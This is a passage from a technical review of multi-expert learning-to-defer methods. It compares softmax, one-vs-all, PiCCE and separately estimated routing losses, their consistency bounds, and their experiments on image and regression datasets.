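The setup could hardly have shown a difference between the losses, because exactly one expert is right on every image, which makes the 2023 and 2025 weights the same, and both methods used the logistic loss. The differences of 0.17 to 0.81 points must have another cause, such as the fixed score for one agent in the 2023 method, details of the training, or chance. The router's task is also simpler than classifying the images. It only has to recognise which of three groups of classes an image belongs to, because the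 expert for that group then answers perfectly.

The paper's one-stage experiments show that when consulting experts is free, systems with similar accuracy can route cases very differently. On SVHN, three training losses produced systems with accuracies of 95.78%, 95.91% and 96.08%, which answered 78.93%, 64.66% and 27.11% of the cases, respectively, without deferring. Even a small fee for each consultation would have made their total costs very different.

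The experiment on realizable consistency used generated data for which a perfect linear system exists. The paper's new losses came close to 100% accuracy as the training set grew, and two earlier losses did not. However, all of these were one-stage losses. The paper has no corresponding experiment for the two-stage losses, so it does not test the case where the 2023 and 2025 versions should differ most, which is when a perfect router exists and the agents are often right together.

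## What happens as the number of experts grows

A router can always ignore an expert, so adding one to the pool should never raise the lowest achievable loss. With several published training losses, however, the trained system gets worse as developers add experts, even when consulting them adds no penalty.

### Why one softmax over all agents fits poorly

A softmax doesn't suit agents, because its shares add up to 1, while several agents can be right on the same case and their accuracies need not add up to 1. Classes don't have this problem, because each case has exactly one true label.

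Suppose that on some input the predictor is right with probability 0.7 and an expert who is free to consult is right with probability 0.8. Under the 2023 two-stage loss, the optimal router assigns each agent a probability equal to its accuracy divided by the sum of all the agents' accuracies, so the predictor gets 0.7/1.5 = 0.467. Adding nine exact copies of the expert lowers this to 0.7/8.7 = 0.080. The copies add no information, and the best choice is still to defer.

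The optimal router still ranks the agents correctly. In both pools each expert's share is 8/7 of the predictor's, so its score before the softmax is higher by log(8/7), or about 0.134. But a wrong decision now raises the training loss by a smaller percentage. With one expert, the lowest expected loss at this input is 1.04, and wrongly preferring the predictor adds at least 0.003, or about 0.3%. With ten copies, the lowest loss is 20.9, because the copies are right together and can't all have a share near 1. The same mistake then adds at least 0.006, or about 0.03%, so noise in a limited sample can presumably hide the difference more easily.

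### Underfitting in jointly trained classifiers

In one-stage training, the classes share the softmax with the experts. Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended Mozannar and Sontag's loss in this way. Their network has one output for each of *K* classes and one for each of *J* experts. If $q_i$ is the softmax share of output *i*, the loss is

$$-\log q_y(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}\{g_j(x)=y\}\,\log q_{K+j}(x).$$

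This additive softmax loss has one term for the true class and one for each expert who is right. At its minimum, the share of class *k* is its true probability divided by 1 + *A*(*x*), where *A*(*x*) is the sum of the experts' accuracies at *x*.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that this loss makes the classifier itself worse as the pool grows. Earlier work on single experts had found such underfitting only when the loss included an extra penalty for deferring. Liu and colleagues attribute the new problem to *A*(*x*), which they call the expert aggregation term. Adding experts makes the most likely class harder to tell from the others. If two classes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, their shares differ by 0.4/1.8 = 0.222 with one expert of accuracy 0.8, but by only 0.4/9 = 0.044 with ten such experts.

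Their remedy is PiCCE ("Pick the Confident and Correct Expert"). On each training case, it keeps the term for the true class and only one expert term, that of the highest-scoring expert among those who are right. If it chose among all the experts, the loss would jump whenever the choice moved from an expert who is right to one who is wrong. PiCCE also replaces *A*(*x*) with the probability that at least one expert is right, which can't exceed 1. With ten copies of the expert above, the denominator is 1.8 instead of 9.

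To test the remedy, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was right on 85% of images from its own five breeds and 75% of images of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. No two experts shared a breed, so each new one made the pool more capable. The table shows the system's error in per cent for the smallest and largest pools, averaged over three runs. It also includes the one-vs-all loss, which gives each class and expert a separate yes-or-no output.

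| Data and number of experts | Softmax | Softmax with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4 → 20 | 42.74 → 48.00 | 42.10 → 41.32 | 45.77 → 66.56 | 42.41 → 42.25 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 → 20 | 18.48 → 21.13 | 18.32 → 18.11 | 19.46 → 22.91 | 19.10 → 18.63 |
| MiceBone, 2 → 8 | 15.17 → 16.72 | 15.23 → 13.35 | 14.91 → 16.72 | 14.06 → 13.03 |
| Chaoyang, 2 → 8 | 1.32 → 3.35 | 1.22 → 2.04 | 1.51 → 2.48 | 1.46 → 1.02 |

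The experts in the last two rows are people. PiCCE had the lower error with the largest pool in every comparison, though on Chaoyang its softmax version also got worse with more experts. On ImageNet, the softmax system answered about 89% of the images itself whether it had 4 or 20 experts, so most of its extra errors must have come from a worse classifier.

The aggregation term can't be the whole explanation, because the one-vs-all loss deteriorated most on ImageNet and has no common denominator. At its minimum, each class output equals the true class probability, however many experts there are. Another possible cause is that the classifier and the experts' outputs share most of the network, so training one interferes with training the other. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* reports some evidence for this. At the start of training on Fashion-MNIST, the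 expert part of the additive softmax loss produced a gradient in the shared layers about three times as large as the class part did, and the two gradients pointed in largely opposite directions.

### Experts who are right but not chosen

In the same paper, Montreuil and colleagues object that PiCCE pushes down every expert who is right but not chosen. In the softmax version, the loss changes with the score of output *i* at the rate

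$$2q_i - \mathbf{1}\{i=y\} - \mathbf{1}\{i \text{ is the chosen expert}\}.$$

For an expert who is right but not chosen, both indicators are zero and the rate is positive, so gradient descent lowers that expert's score. Suppose a generalist with a share of 0.30 and a specialist with a share of 0.20 are both right. The rates are −0.40 and +0.40, so the generalist's score rises and the specialist's falls, although the case is evidence for both.

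The paper tests this with two simulated experts, a specialist and a generalist, and a region that contains 15% of the cases. Inside the region, the specialist is right with probability 0.75, while the generalist and the best classifier are each right with probability 0.60. Outside it, the best classifier is more accurate than both experts. Over five runs, PiCCE never sent a case from the region to the specialist, and the system's accuracy was 0.843. The paper's own method, which estimates each expert's accuracy separately, sent 99.3% of those cases to the specialist and reached 0.875. The additive softmax loss deferred 87% of all cases, which reduced its accuracy to 0.554.

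This result seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' theorem that PiCCE is Bayes-consistent. The theorem requires that there be a unique best expert, and that adding this expert to any group of the others raise the chance that at least one member is right by more than adding another expert would. The specialist meets both requirements in the region.

The two findings are compatible because PiCCE's loss can have several local minima. In the region, PiCCE gives the higher-scoring expert credit equal to its probability of being right, and the other expert credit equal to the probability that it alone is right. When the specialist scores higher, it gets 0.75 and the generalist gets 0.05. When the generalist scores higher, it gets 0.60 and the specialist gets 0.20. Either way, the higher-scoring expert gets more credit and so keeps the higher score. The lowest expected loss is about 0.26 less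 when the specialist scores higher, so the global minimum gives the right decision, but gradient descent can converge to the other minimum. The generalist probably got the higher score because it is right three times as often as the specialist outside the region.

### Estimating each expert's accuracy separately

Montreuil and colleagues propose a loss without a softmax over agents. A softmax over the classes alone gives the class probabilities $\pi_k(x)$. Each expert has its own score *s*, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns it into $u_j(x)$, an estimate of the probability that expert *j* is right. The sigmoid keeps each estimate between 0 and 1, but nothing forces the estimates to add up to 1. If $t_j$ is 1 when expert *j* is right and 0 otherwise, the loss is

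$$-\log \pi_y(x) - \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(t_j\log u_j(x) + (1-t_j)\log\big(1-u_j(x)\big)\Big).$$

The first term trains the classifier as usual. The second, weighted by λ, averages a yes-or-no prediction loss over the experts. At the minimum over all functions, $\pi_k(x)$ is the true probability of class *k* and $u_j(x)$ is the true accuracy of expert *j* at *x*. In the opening example, the estimates are 0.7 for the model and 0.8 for each expert, whether there is one copy of the expert or ten. The system defers when the highest $u_j(x)$ exceeds the highest $\pi_k(x)$, which extends Narasimhan and colleagues' plug-in rule to several experts.

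The paper proves that

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}} - \mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}^* \;\le\; \max\left\{\sqrt{2},\,\sqrt{2J/\lambda}\right\}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_L-\mathcal{E}_L^*},$$

where the starred terms are the lowest values over all functions. The proof first bounds the cost of a wrong decision. If the model's estimate is 0.05 too high and an expert's is 0.05 too low, the system can wrongly keep a case, but this costs at most 0.10. In general, the cost is at most twice the largest estimation error. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then bounds each estimation error by the square root of half the corresponding excess log loss. Dividing by each expert's weight, λ/*J*, gives the constant.

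If λ grows in proportion to *J*, the constant doesn't depend on the number of experts. With λ = *J* it is √2. But the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment used λ = 1/2, which makes the constant 5.7 for 8 experts and 11.3 for 32. For the additive softmax loss the constant is √(2(*J* + 1)), which is 4.2 for 8 experts and 8.1 for 32. These smaller constants don't make the additive loss better, because multiplying a loss by a number also changes its constant, but they do mean that the bound can't explain the experimental results below.

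#### The rule with fees

When expert *j* charges a fee $\beta_j$, the cost of an error plus the fee can exceed 1. The method therefore picks a number *B* that is at least 1 plus the highest fee, and trains $u_j$ to predict $1-c_j/B$ instead of $t_j$. The system defers when

$$\max_j u_j(x) \;>\; \frac{B-1+\max_k \pi_k(x)}{B}.$$

In the first section's example, the expected costs including fees were 0.30 for the predictor, 0.25 for expert 1 and 0.35 for expert 2. With *B* = 1.25, the experts' ideal estimates are 0.80 and 0.72, and the right-hand side is 0.76, so the system correctly picks expert 1. Developers could also train on plain correctness and subtract each fee from the finished estimate, as the plug-in rule does for one expert. This gives the same decisions if the estimates are exact.

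The paper tests fees on Fashion-MNIST with eight simulated specialists, the first of which has the highest fee. At the highest fees tested, which ranged from 0.80 down to 0.10, the system's average cost was 0.0818, compared with 0.0844 for a classifier that never deferred. Every other deferral loss in the comparison gave a higher average cost than never deferring.

### One-vs-all and asymmetric softmax

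An estimate of an expert's accuracy is calibrated if the expert is right in 70% of the cases where the estimate is 0.7, and likewise for every other value. A developer can recover such estimates from the additive softmax loss by dividing each expert's share by the total share of the classes. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) points out that the result can exceed 1, so it isn't always a valid probability. With two classes that the model can't tell apart and one perfect expert, the ideal shares are 1/4 for each class and 1/2 for the expert, which correctly gives the expert an accuracy of 1. If the network raises the expert's share to 0.6, the estimate becomes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

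Verma and colleagues point out that with several experts, an error in one expert's share also distorts the accuracy estimates for the others. Ten experts with accuracy 0.8 should each have a share of 0.089, leaving 0.111 for the classes. If the network moves 0.02 from the classes to one expert, the estimate for each of the other nine rises from 0.80 to 0.98.

The one-vs-all loss avoids both problems by giving every class and every expert its own sigmoid, so it estimated experts separately before the 2026 loss did. At its minimum, the outputs equal the true class probabilities and the experts' true accuracies. With equal weight on all outputs, the constant in its bound is √2 for any number of experts. However, Verma and colleagues report trade-offs between the softmax and one-vs-all losses in practice.

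One weakness is that the class outputs need not add up to 1 before training reaches the minimum. In an example from Montreuil and colleagues, three classes have outputs of 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69, and the best expert has 0.70. The system keeps the case because 0.77 is higher than 0.70, but three almost equally likely classes can't each have a probability near 0.77. A softmax over the scores behind these outputs gives the top class about 0.40, so the system defers to the expert.

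Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, 2023) argue that the softmax doesn't cause estimates of expert accuracy above 1. They prove that the problem affects every additive loss whose base loss is symmetric, meaning it treats class and expert outputs interchangeably. Capping the estimates at 1 is a poor remedy, because the true accuracy may be anywhere below 1.

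Their alternative, the asymmetric softmax, applies an ordinary softmax to the classes. For several experts, it estimates the accuracy of an expert with score *s* as

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+R},$$

where *R* is the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over all classes except the one with the highest score. The top class's probability has the same form, with its own score in place of *s*, so comparing the two scores gives the same decision as comparing the two probabilities. At the minimum, this loss also recovers the true class probabilities and accuracies.

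The drawback is that *R* contains class scores, so errors in the experts' estimates affect the classifier's training. Montreuil and colleagues give an example in which four experts' estimates are too high by 0.80 in total. The gradient for a wrong class changes from +0.25 to −0.15, so the training step raises that class's score instead of lowering it. Their own loss avoids this interference, although the classifier and the experts' outputs can still affect each other through shared layers.

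### Redundant experts on CIFAR-10

Montreuil and colleagues trained each loss on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 and 32 simulated experts. The best expert was right on about 70% of images, whatever they showed, and each further expert was one percentage point less accurate. Whenever a weaker expert was right, so were all the stronger ones. A perfect router would therefore ignore every expert but the first, and use that one only when the model was less than 70% sure. The table gives mean accuracies over four runs:

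| Loss | System, 8 experts | System, 16 | System, 32 | Classifier alone, 8 → 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.909 → 0.908 |
| No deferral | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.908 | 0.910 → 0.908 |
| One-vs-all | 0.901 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.875 → 0.844 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.860 | 0.827 | 0.783 | 0.831 → 0.680 |
| PiCCE (softmax) | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.859 | 0.888 → 0.880 |
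| Additive softmax | 0.815 | 0.790 | 0.712 | 0.902 → 0.872 |

Only the system with separate estimates did better than never deferring. As Liu and colleagues would predict, PiCCE stopped performance from declining as the number of experts grew, but it still sent about 37% of the images to experts who were worse than the classifier on average.

Under the additive softmax loss, poor routing lowered the score more than the weaker classifier did. With 32 experts, the classifier alone would have scored 0.872, but the system deferred about 70% of the images and scored 0.712. On ImageNet, by contrast, the share of deferred images hardly changed.

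The comparison favours the authors' method in one respect. They used validation data to choose λ = 1/2, so with 32 experts each expert's term had a weight of 1/64, while one-vs-all gave every expert full weight. Some of the stability may come from this lower weight. In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST with 8 experts, system accuracy stayed between 0.957 and 0.959 as the weight rose from 1/128 to 1, which suggests that the weight matters little with that many experts. The test did not include full weight with 32 experts.

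Redundancy doesn't always do so much harm. On Fashion-MNIST, copying eight useful specialists until the pool had 32 members lowered the additive softmax system's accuracy only from 0.933 to 0.929. The separate estimates reached 0.959 with both pools. They still led by 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points when the classifier and the experts' outputs had separate networks, so competition for shared layers can't explain the whole difference between the two losses.

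### Human answers on CIFAR-10H

Differences were much smaller with real people. CIFAR-10H adds answers from 2,571 online workers to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In their experiment with a frozen pretrained network, Montreuil and colleagues used 5, 10 or 20 of these answers per image. They repeated it for five random draws of answers, with three runs each:

| Loss | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
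|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| One-vs-all | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.959 | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| PiCCE (softmax) | 0.956 | 0.957 | 0.955 |
| Additive softmax | 0.955 | 0.953 | 0.954 |

The largest difference in any column is 1.2 percentage points, and the results for the separate estimates varied by about 0.4 points between draws. The lead over one-vs-all with five answers is therefore too small to mean much.

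Deferring every image would have been nearly as accurate as using the best router. A router trained with another loss in the comparison did defer every image, and its accuracy was about 0.95. The separate estimates were roughly one percentage point more accurate and answered about half the images without a person. Measuring the value of those saved consultations would require a fee for each consultation.

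The experiment also provides little evidence about how well the router chooses between experts. "Expert 3" could be a different worker on each image, so the router could not learn any one person's strengths. The experiment mainly tests whether the system defers on the right images.

### What changes when the predictor is frozen

Freezing the classifier prevents the experts' answers from damaging it. Routing can still be poor, and on CIFAR-10 poor routing accounted for more of the additive softmax loss's problem than damage to the classifier did.

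Agents also still compete inside a softmax router. With the 2023 two-stage loss, if *N* agents are right on a case, training lowers the score of any expert among them whose router probability is above 1/*N*. Suppose the predictor and ten experts are all right, and the best expert has a probability of 0.3. The step lowers that expert's score because 0.3 is more than 1/11, although the expert did nothing wrong. Other cases should offset this if the data are plentiful and the router is flexible. A small router with few examples has less chance to recover. (The cost-sum weights used for regression have a further problem, because they shrink the differences between the scores themselves as the pool grows.)

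There is little direct evidence on how much this competition hurts performance when the predictor is frozen. The closest is the schedule study on Fashion-MNIST, where the softmax router scored four to five points below separate estimates with the same frozen classifier and did no better than that classifier alone. But that router used cost-sum weights, and the paper has no such test of the 2023 loss.

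Separate estimates, unlike a softmax router, work only if the frozen model's confidence is calibrated, because the system compares that confidence directly with the experts' estimated accuracies. Suppose the model reports a confidence of 0.95 on cases where it is right only 70% of the time, and the system correctly estimates an expert's accuracy on them at 0.80. The system keeps these cases and makes 10 more errors per 100 than it would by deferring, even if its estimates for all the experts are perfect.

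A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's class scores by one number chosen on held-out data. It can reduce general overconfidence, but it can't correct a model that is overconfident on one kind of case and underconfident on another. Developers could instead treat the predictor as one more agent and train a sigmoid output to estimate how likely the predictor is to be right, using cases the predictor was not trained on. This also works for a closed model that returns only an answer.

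Even with calibrated confidence and separate estimates, a large pool can make the system defer too often, because it compares the model with the highest of many uncertain estimates. Suppose the model is right with probability 0.70 and each of ten experts is right with probability 0.65. If the estimates for the experts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest will average about 0.73, so the system will usually defer even though the model is more accurate.

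## Deferral when the prediction is a number

Many predictors output a number, such as tomorrow's temperature or the price of a house. The router still solves a classification problem, because it picks one of *J* + 1 agents whatever kind of answer they give. But the losses from the previous sections have to be modified.

One-stage classification losses add a score for each expert to the class scores, but a model that predicts a temperature has no class scores to extend. Score-based two-stage training also needs class scores, because it uses the predictor's highest one as the score of agent 0. The predicted number can't replace that score because its size doesn't indicate confidence; a forecast of 30 degrees is no more certain than a forecast of 5. In *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (2024), Mao and colleagues therefore use a separate router with its own score for every agent, including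 the predictor.

The 2023 weights are also a problem because they can be negative. Each weight equals 1 minus the agent's cost, so a squared error of 13 would give a weight of −12, and the logistic loss could then fall without limit.

### The best choice under squared error

Write μ(*x*) for the average outcome at input *x*. The predictor's expected squared error there is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-h(x))^2\mid X=x\right] = \mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X=x) + \left(h(x)-\mu(x)\right)^2.$$

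The cross term disappears because *Y* − μ(*x*) averages zero. The expected squared error at *x* is therefore the variance of *Y* given *x* plus the predictor's squared bias, which is the square of its distance from μ(*x*). A perfect predictor has zero bias, but its expected error still includes the variance.

Suppose the variance at some input is 4, and an expert has an expected squared error of 9 and a fee of 2, for a total of 11. If the predictor is off by 3, its expected squared error is 4 + 9 = 13, so the expert should answer. If the predictor is off by only 1, its expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5, so it should keep the case.

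When the expert is another model that sees the same input, its error of 9 also includes the variance of 4, which leaves a squared bias of 5. The variance cancels when the two errors are compared, so the system should defer when the predictor's squared bias exceeds the expert's by more than the fee. Here it does, because 9 is more than 5 + 2. Noise in the outcome is therefore no reason to defer to such a model, however uncertain it makes the prediction. If the variance rose from 4 to 100, the total would be 109 for the predictor and 107 for the expert, including the fee, and the expert would still be better by 2.

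An expert with private information can do better. If the expert's answer *M* varies among cases with the same input, its expected squared error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)+\mathrm{Var}(M\mid x)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,M\mid x)+\left(\mathbb{E}[M\mid x]-\mu(x)\right)^2.$$

A doctor who has examined the patient tends to give higher answers when the outcome is higher, so the covariance is positive and can bring the error below the variance of 4, which no function of *x* alone can do.

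Developers can rarely measure variance and bias separately, because most inputs occur only once in their data. The router doesn't require separate measurements, because it learns from each agent's recorded squared error, which on average equals the sum of the two.

The fee has to be in squared units of the outcome. If developers switch from measuring the outcome in metres to centimetres, every squared error grows by a factor of 10,000, and the fee must grow by the same factor to keep the decisions unchanged.

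The choice of error measure can also change which agent is best. An expert who is off by 1 on nine cases and by 10 on the tenth has a mean squared error of 10.9 and a mean absolute error of 1.9. An agent that is always off by 3 has a mean squared error of 9 and a mean absolute error of 3, so it is better only on squared error. The training method of Mao and colleagues works with either measure, or any other with an upper bound.

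### A loss built from the other agents' costs

The router selects agent *j* exactly when it passes over all the other agents. With *J* + 1 agents, this gives the identity

$$\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=j\} = \sum_{k\neq j}\mathbf{1}\{r(x)\neq k\} - (J-1).$$

If the router selects *j*, all *J* terms in the sum are 1 and the right side is 1. If it selects another agent, one of those terms is 0 and the right side is 0. Let $c_0(x,y)$ be the predictor's error $\mathsf{L}(h(x),y)$, and let $c_j(x,y)$ be expert *j*'s error plus fee. Substituting the identity into the deferral loss and collecting terms gives

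$$L_{\text{def}} = \sum_{j=0}^{J}\Big(\sum_{k\neq j}c_k(x,y)\Big)\mathbf{1}\{r(x)\neq j\} - (J-1)\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j(x,y).$$

The penalty for passing over an agent is the summed cost of all the others. This is large when the others are expensive, which is when the router should have chosen that agent. For two-stage training, Mao and colleagues replace each indicator with a multiclass loss ℓ and drop the last term, as in classification:

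$$L_h(r,x,y)=\sum_{j=0}^{J}\Big(\sum_{k\neq j}c_k(x,y)\Big)\,\ell(r,x,j).$$

Suppose the predictor has a cost of 13, the expert above has a cost of 11, and we add a second expert with a cost of 16. The weights are 11 + 16 = 27 for the predictor, 13 + 16 = 29 for the first expert and 13 + 11 = 24 for the second. The agent with the lowest cost has the largest weight, and no weight can be negative, however large the errors are.

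With one expert, each agent's weight is the other's cost, as in the router loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used for classification. With more experts, adding a constant to every cost in the 2025 classification loss gives these weights, so the proof of realizable consistency fails here too. Montreuil and colleagues use the same weights for tasks that require predicting both a class and a number.

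The one-stage loss subtracts one further term:

$$L(h,r,x,y)=L_h(r,x,y)-(J-1)\,\mathsf{L}(h(x),y).$$

With a frozen predictor the extra term is a constant, which is why the two-stage loss can omit it. When the predictor is still learning, the term affects how much it learns from each case. In the one-stage loss, the predictor's error is multiplied by

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ell(r,x,j)-(J-1).$$

The logistic loss uses logarithms to base 2, so it is at least 1 for every agent the router doesn't choose, and this factor can't be negative. With one expert, the factor is 6.64 when the router gives the predictor a probability of 0.99, and 0.0145 when it gives the expert 0.99. The predictor therefore learns almost entirely from the cases it will answer, which is the specialisation that joint training is supposed to provide.

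With three experts, much of this effect disappears. If the router gives the predictor a probability of 0.97 and each expert 0.01, the factor is 17.9. If it gives one expert 0.97 and the predictor and the other two experts 0.01 each, the factor is still 11.3, because the loss terms for those two experts are large. The predictor therefore still learns a lot from cases that the router sends to an expert.

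### How the weights flatten

The cost sums rank the agents correctly, but they make the agents look more alike as the pool grows. Let $\bar c_j$ be agent *j*'s expected cost at an input and *S* the sum of all *J* + 1 expected costs. The router probabilities that minimise the logistic loss are

$$p_j^* = \frac{S-\bar c_j}{J\,S}.$$

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* uses these probabilities in its proofs. Suppose one agent has an expected cost of 0.1 and nine have 0.3, so that *S* is 2.8. The cheap agent's weight is 2.7 and each of the others has 2.5. Dividing by 9 × 2.8 = 25.2 gives probabilities of 0.107 and 0.099, although the cheap agent costs only a third as much. The table shows what happens with other numbers of agents at the same costs:

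| Agents | Best agent's probability | Each other agent's | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.01007 | 0.01000 | 0.0068 |

The last column shows the gap the router must put between the best agent's score and another agent's. With the 2023 weights of 0.9 and 0.7, this gap would be 0.25 for any number of agents. With the cost sums, it is larger than 0.25 in a very small pool and much smaller in a large one.

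The training loss also becomes less sensitive to mistakes as the number of agents grows. In every row of the table, choosing a higher-cost agent adds 0.20 to the cost. With two agents, this mistake raises the expected surrogate loss by at least 23% of its minimum. With ten agents, the increase can be as small as 0.007%, which could easily go undetected when a router is fitted to a limited sample.

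Noise in the outcome flattens the probabilities further, because its variance is part of every model's cost under squared error. If the variance adds 1 to each of the ten costs, the best choice stays the same, but the probabilities become 0.1016 and 0.0998.

Subtracting the same amount from every agent's weight would reduce the problem. The 2023 weights and the cost sums both have the form $B-c_j$, where $B$ is the same for every agent on a given case. It is 1 in the 2023 loss and the total cost of all agents here. Any $B$ at least as large as the highest cost on the case keeps the weights nonnegative and ranks the agents correctly on average. The smallest such $B$ is the highest cost itself. If one of the ten agents had cost 0.1 on every case and the other nine had cost 0.3, this choice would give the first agent a weight of 0.2 and the rest 0, so the ideal router would give the first agent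 all the probability. Real costs vary from case to case, so the contrast would be weaker. Mao and colleagues tested only the cost sums, so their experiments don't measure how much this change would help.

### What the consistency bound allows

When the minimizability gaps are zero, the bound of Mao and colleagues on the excess deferral loss is ε₁ + Γ(ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are the excess losses of the first and second stage. The first term needs no conversion, unlike in classification, because the first stage can minimise squared error directly. For the logistic loss,

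$$\Gamma(t)=\sqrt{2J\,(C_0+C_1+\dots+C_J)\,t},$$

where $C_j$ is the highest cost that agent *j* can have.

With three experts and costs up to 1, ε₂ = 0.01 gives √(2 × 3 × 4 × 0.01) = 0.49. The theorem therefore allows that a router within 0.01 of the minimum could still lose almost half of the highest possible cost per case. Lowering the bound to 0.05 requires an ε₂ of about 0.0001. With nine experts, an ε₂ of 0.01 gives a bound of 1.34, which guarantees nothing because no agent's cost can exceed 1.

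This growth has the same cause as the flattening. The proof divides the weights by their sum, *J* × *S*, applies the ordinary classification bound and multiplies the result by that sum. If every agent has a similar cost, the sum grows roughly with the square of the number of experts, and Γ grows in proportion to the number of experts. The bound has an advantage over the published 2023 bound because it has no denominator that could be zero.

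For a single expert, the paper has a factor of ½ in the logistic version of Γ, but by its own theorem the factor should be √2. The thesis repeats the error. With costs up to 1 and ε₂ = 0.01, the theorem bounds the excess deferral loss by 0.20, whereas the printed formula gives 0.07. The smaller bound isn't valid. If the two agents cost 1.0 and 0.8, a router can choose the worse one with a surrogate loss only 0.011 above the minimum, for an excess deferral loss of 0.20.

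### Experiments on Airfoil, Housing and Concrete

Mao and colleagues tested both versions on three small public data sets. The targets are the noise from an aerofoil, house prices and the strength of concrete. The predictor and the router were linear, and the experts were neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers. For each of three random splits, the authors trained on 60% of the data, used 20% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%. The table gives the system's mean squared error without fees, with the standard deviation over the three runs:

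| Data | Predictor alone | Training | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 23.35 ± 1.90 | One-stage | 18.98 ± 2.44 | 13.16 ± 0.93 | 8.53 ± 1.57 |
| | | Two-stage | 18.64 ± 1.96 | 13.33 ± 0.92 | 8.81 ± 1.56 |
| Housing | 22.72 ± 7.68 | One-stage | 14.85 ± 5.40 | 14.75 ± 3.53 | 12.43 ± 2.03 |
| | | Two-stage | 16.26 ± 5.58 | 14.82 ± 3.60 | 12.02 ± 1.97 |
| Concrete | 120.20 ± 8.09 | One-stage | 104.38 ± 5.55 | 41.08 ± 2.05 | 37.83 ± 2.60 |
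| | | Two-stage | 114.73 ± 6.50 | 44.46 ± 5.34 | 36.75 ± 1.76 |

One-stage training had the lower error in six of these nine comparisons and in eight of the nine with fees. The authors attribute this mainly to errors accumulating over the two stages. The evidence is weak because most of the differences are much smaller than the standard deviations. The clearest difference is on Concrete with one expert, where one-stage training lowered the error from 114.73 to 104.38. This reduction is about twice the standard error one would estimate from three independent runs.

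With three experts on Concrete, the order reversed, and two-stage training had an error of 36.75 against 37.83 for one-stage training. This is consistent with the one-stage loss specialising the predictor less in larger pools. A simpler explanation is that the linear predictor hardly matters once strong experts are available. The thesis reports that on Housing, without fees, the two-stage system's predictor kept 9% of the cases with one expert, 7% with two and 1% with three. With so few cases left to the predictor, training it differently could hardly have changed the system's error.

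The thesis also tests using one expert for every input, a baseline missing from the 2023 classification experiments. On Housing, the three experts alone had errors of 17.37, 15.07 and 12.72. The two-stage system with all three reached 12.02, which is 0.70 better than the best expert alone, with standard deviations of about 2. A router that chose only between the predictor and the best expert reached 12.36. Most of the drop from 22.72 to 12.02 therefore came from having a good expert rather than from choosing well among the agents.

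In the runs with fees, the fees for the three experts were 4, 8 and 12. The paper's table leaves them out of the error, but the two-stage system often reduced the error by enough to show that it was worth using even with the fees included. On Airfoil with one expert, its squared error was 19.15, which was 4.20 lower than the predictor's alone. The fee was 4, so the system's error plus fees would have been lower than the predictor's error even if it had deferred every case. The same reasoning works on Airfoil and Concrete for every number of experts. It fails on Housing with two or three experts, where the reduction was smaller than the highest fee and the result depends on how often the router chose each expert.

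Comparing results with and without fees also shows how much they vary. On Concrete with two experts, adding fees lowered the two-stage system's squared error from 44.46 to 39.93. A fee gives the router no information for improving its predictions, so this change of 4.53 must come from chance or imperfect training. The change is larger than the difference between one-stage and two-stage training in every comparison except the two on Concrete with one expert.

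The results on Concrete also show how weak the theorem is when the predictor is linear. The experts see the same inputs as the predictor, so choosing among them cannot bring the expected error below the average variance of the outcome given those inputs. The system's error of 36.75 suggests that this variance is at most about 37. If so, the linear predictor's error of 120.20 is at least 83 above the lowest error any function could reach. A linear model with an intercept can output any number at a single input, so the predictor's term in the full bound is also at least 83, more than twice the system's total error.

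### Rejection and human help with a single expert

Before this work, research on regression mostly considered a single alternative to the predictor. In regression with rejection, the system pays a fixed penalty *c* when it declines to answer. It should do so when

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X=x)+\left(h(x)-\mu(x)\right)^2>c.$$

The variance doesn't cancel in rejection, because the penalty doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose the variance is 20 and the predictor's squared bias is 1, so its expected loss is 21. With a rejection penalty of 11, the system should decline the case. But if the alternative is a model with a squared bias of 5 and a fee of 2, deferring has an expected loss of 27, so the predictor should answer. A rule that has learned to reject noisy inputs can therefore be a poor guide to when to defer.

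If the predictor equals μ, only the variance remains, and the task is to find the inputs where it exceeds *c*. Zaoui, Denis and Hebiri (2020) studied non-parametric methods for regression with rejection, including nearest neighbours, where the spread of the neighbours' outcomes gives an estimate of the variance.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, by Cheng and colleagues, instead uses a surrogate loss to train the predictor and the rejection function together. Mao and colleagues show that this loss is their one-stage loss in the special case of one expert, squared error and a cost that doesn't depend on the true outcome. They also cite Cheng and colleagues' finding that selective methods, which minimise the error on accepted cases at a fixed acceptance rate, did worse than training the two functions together.

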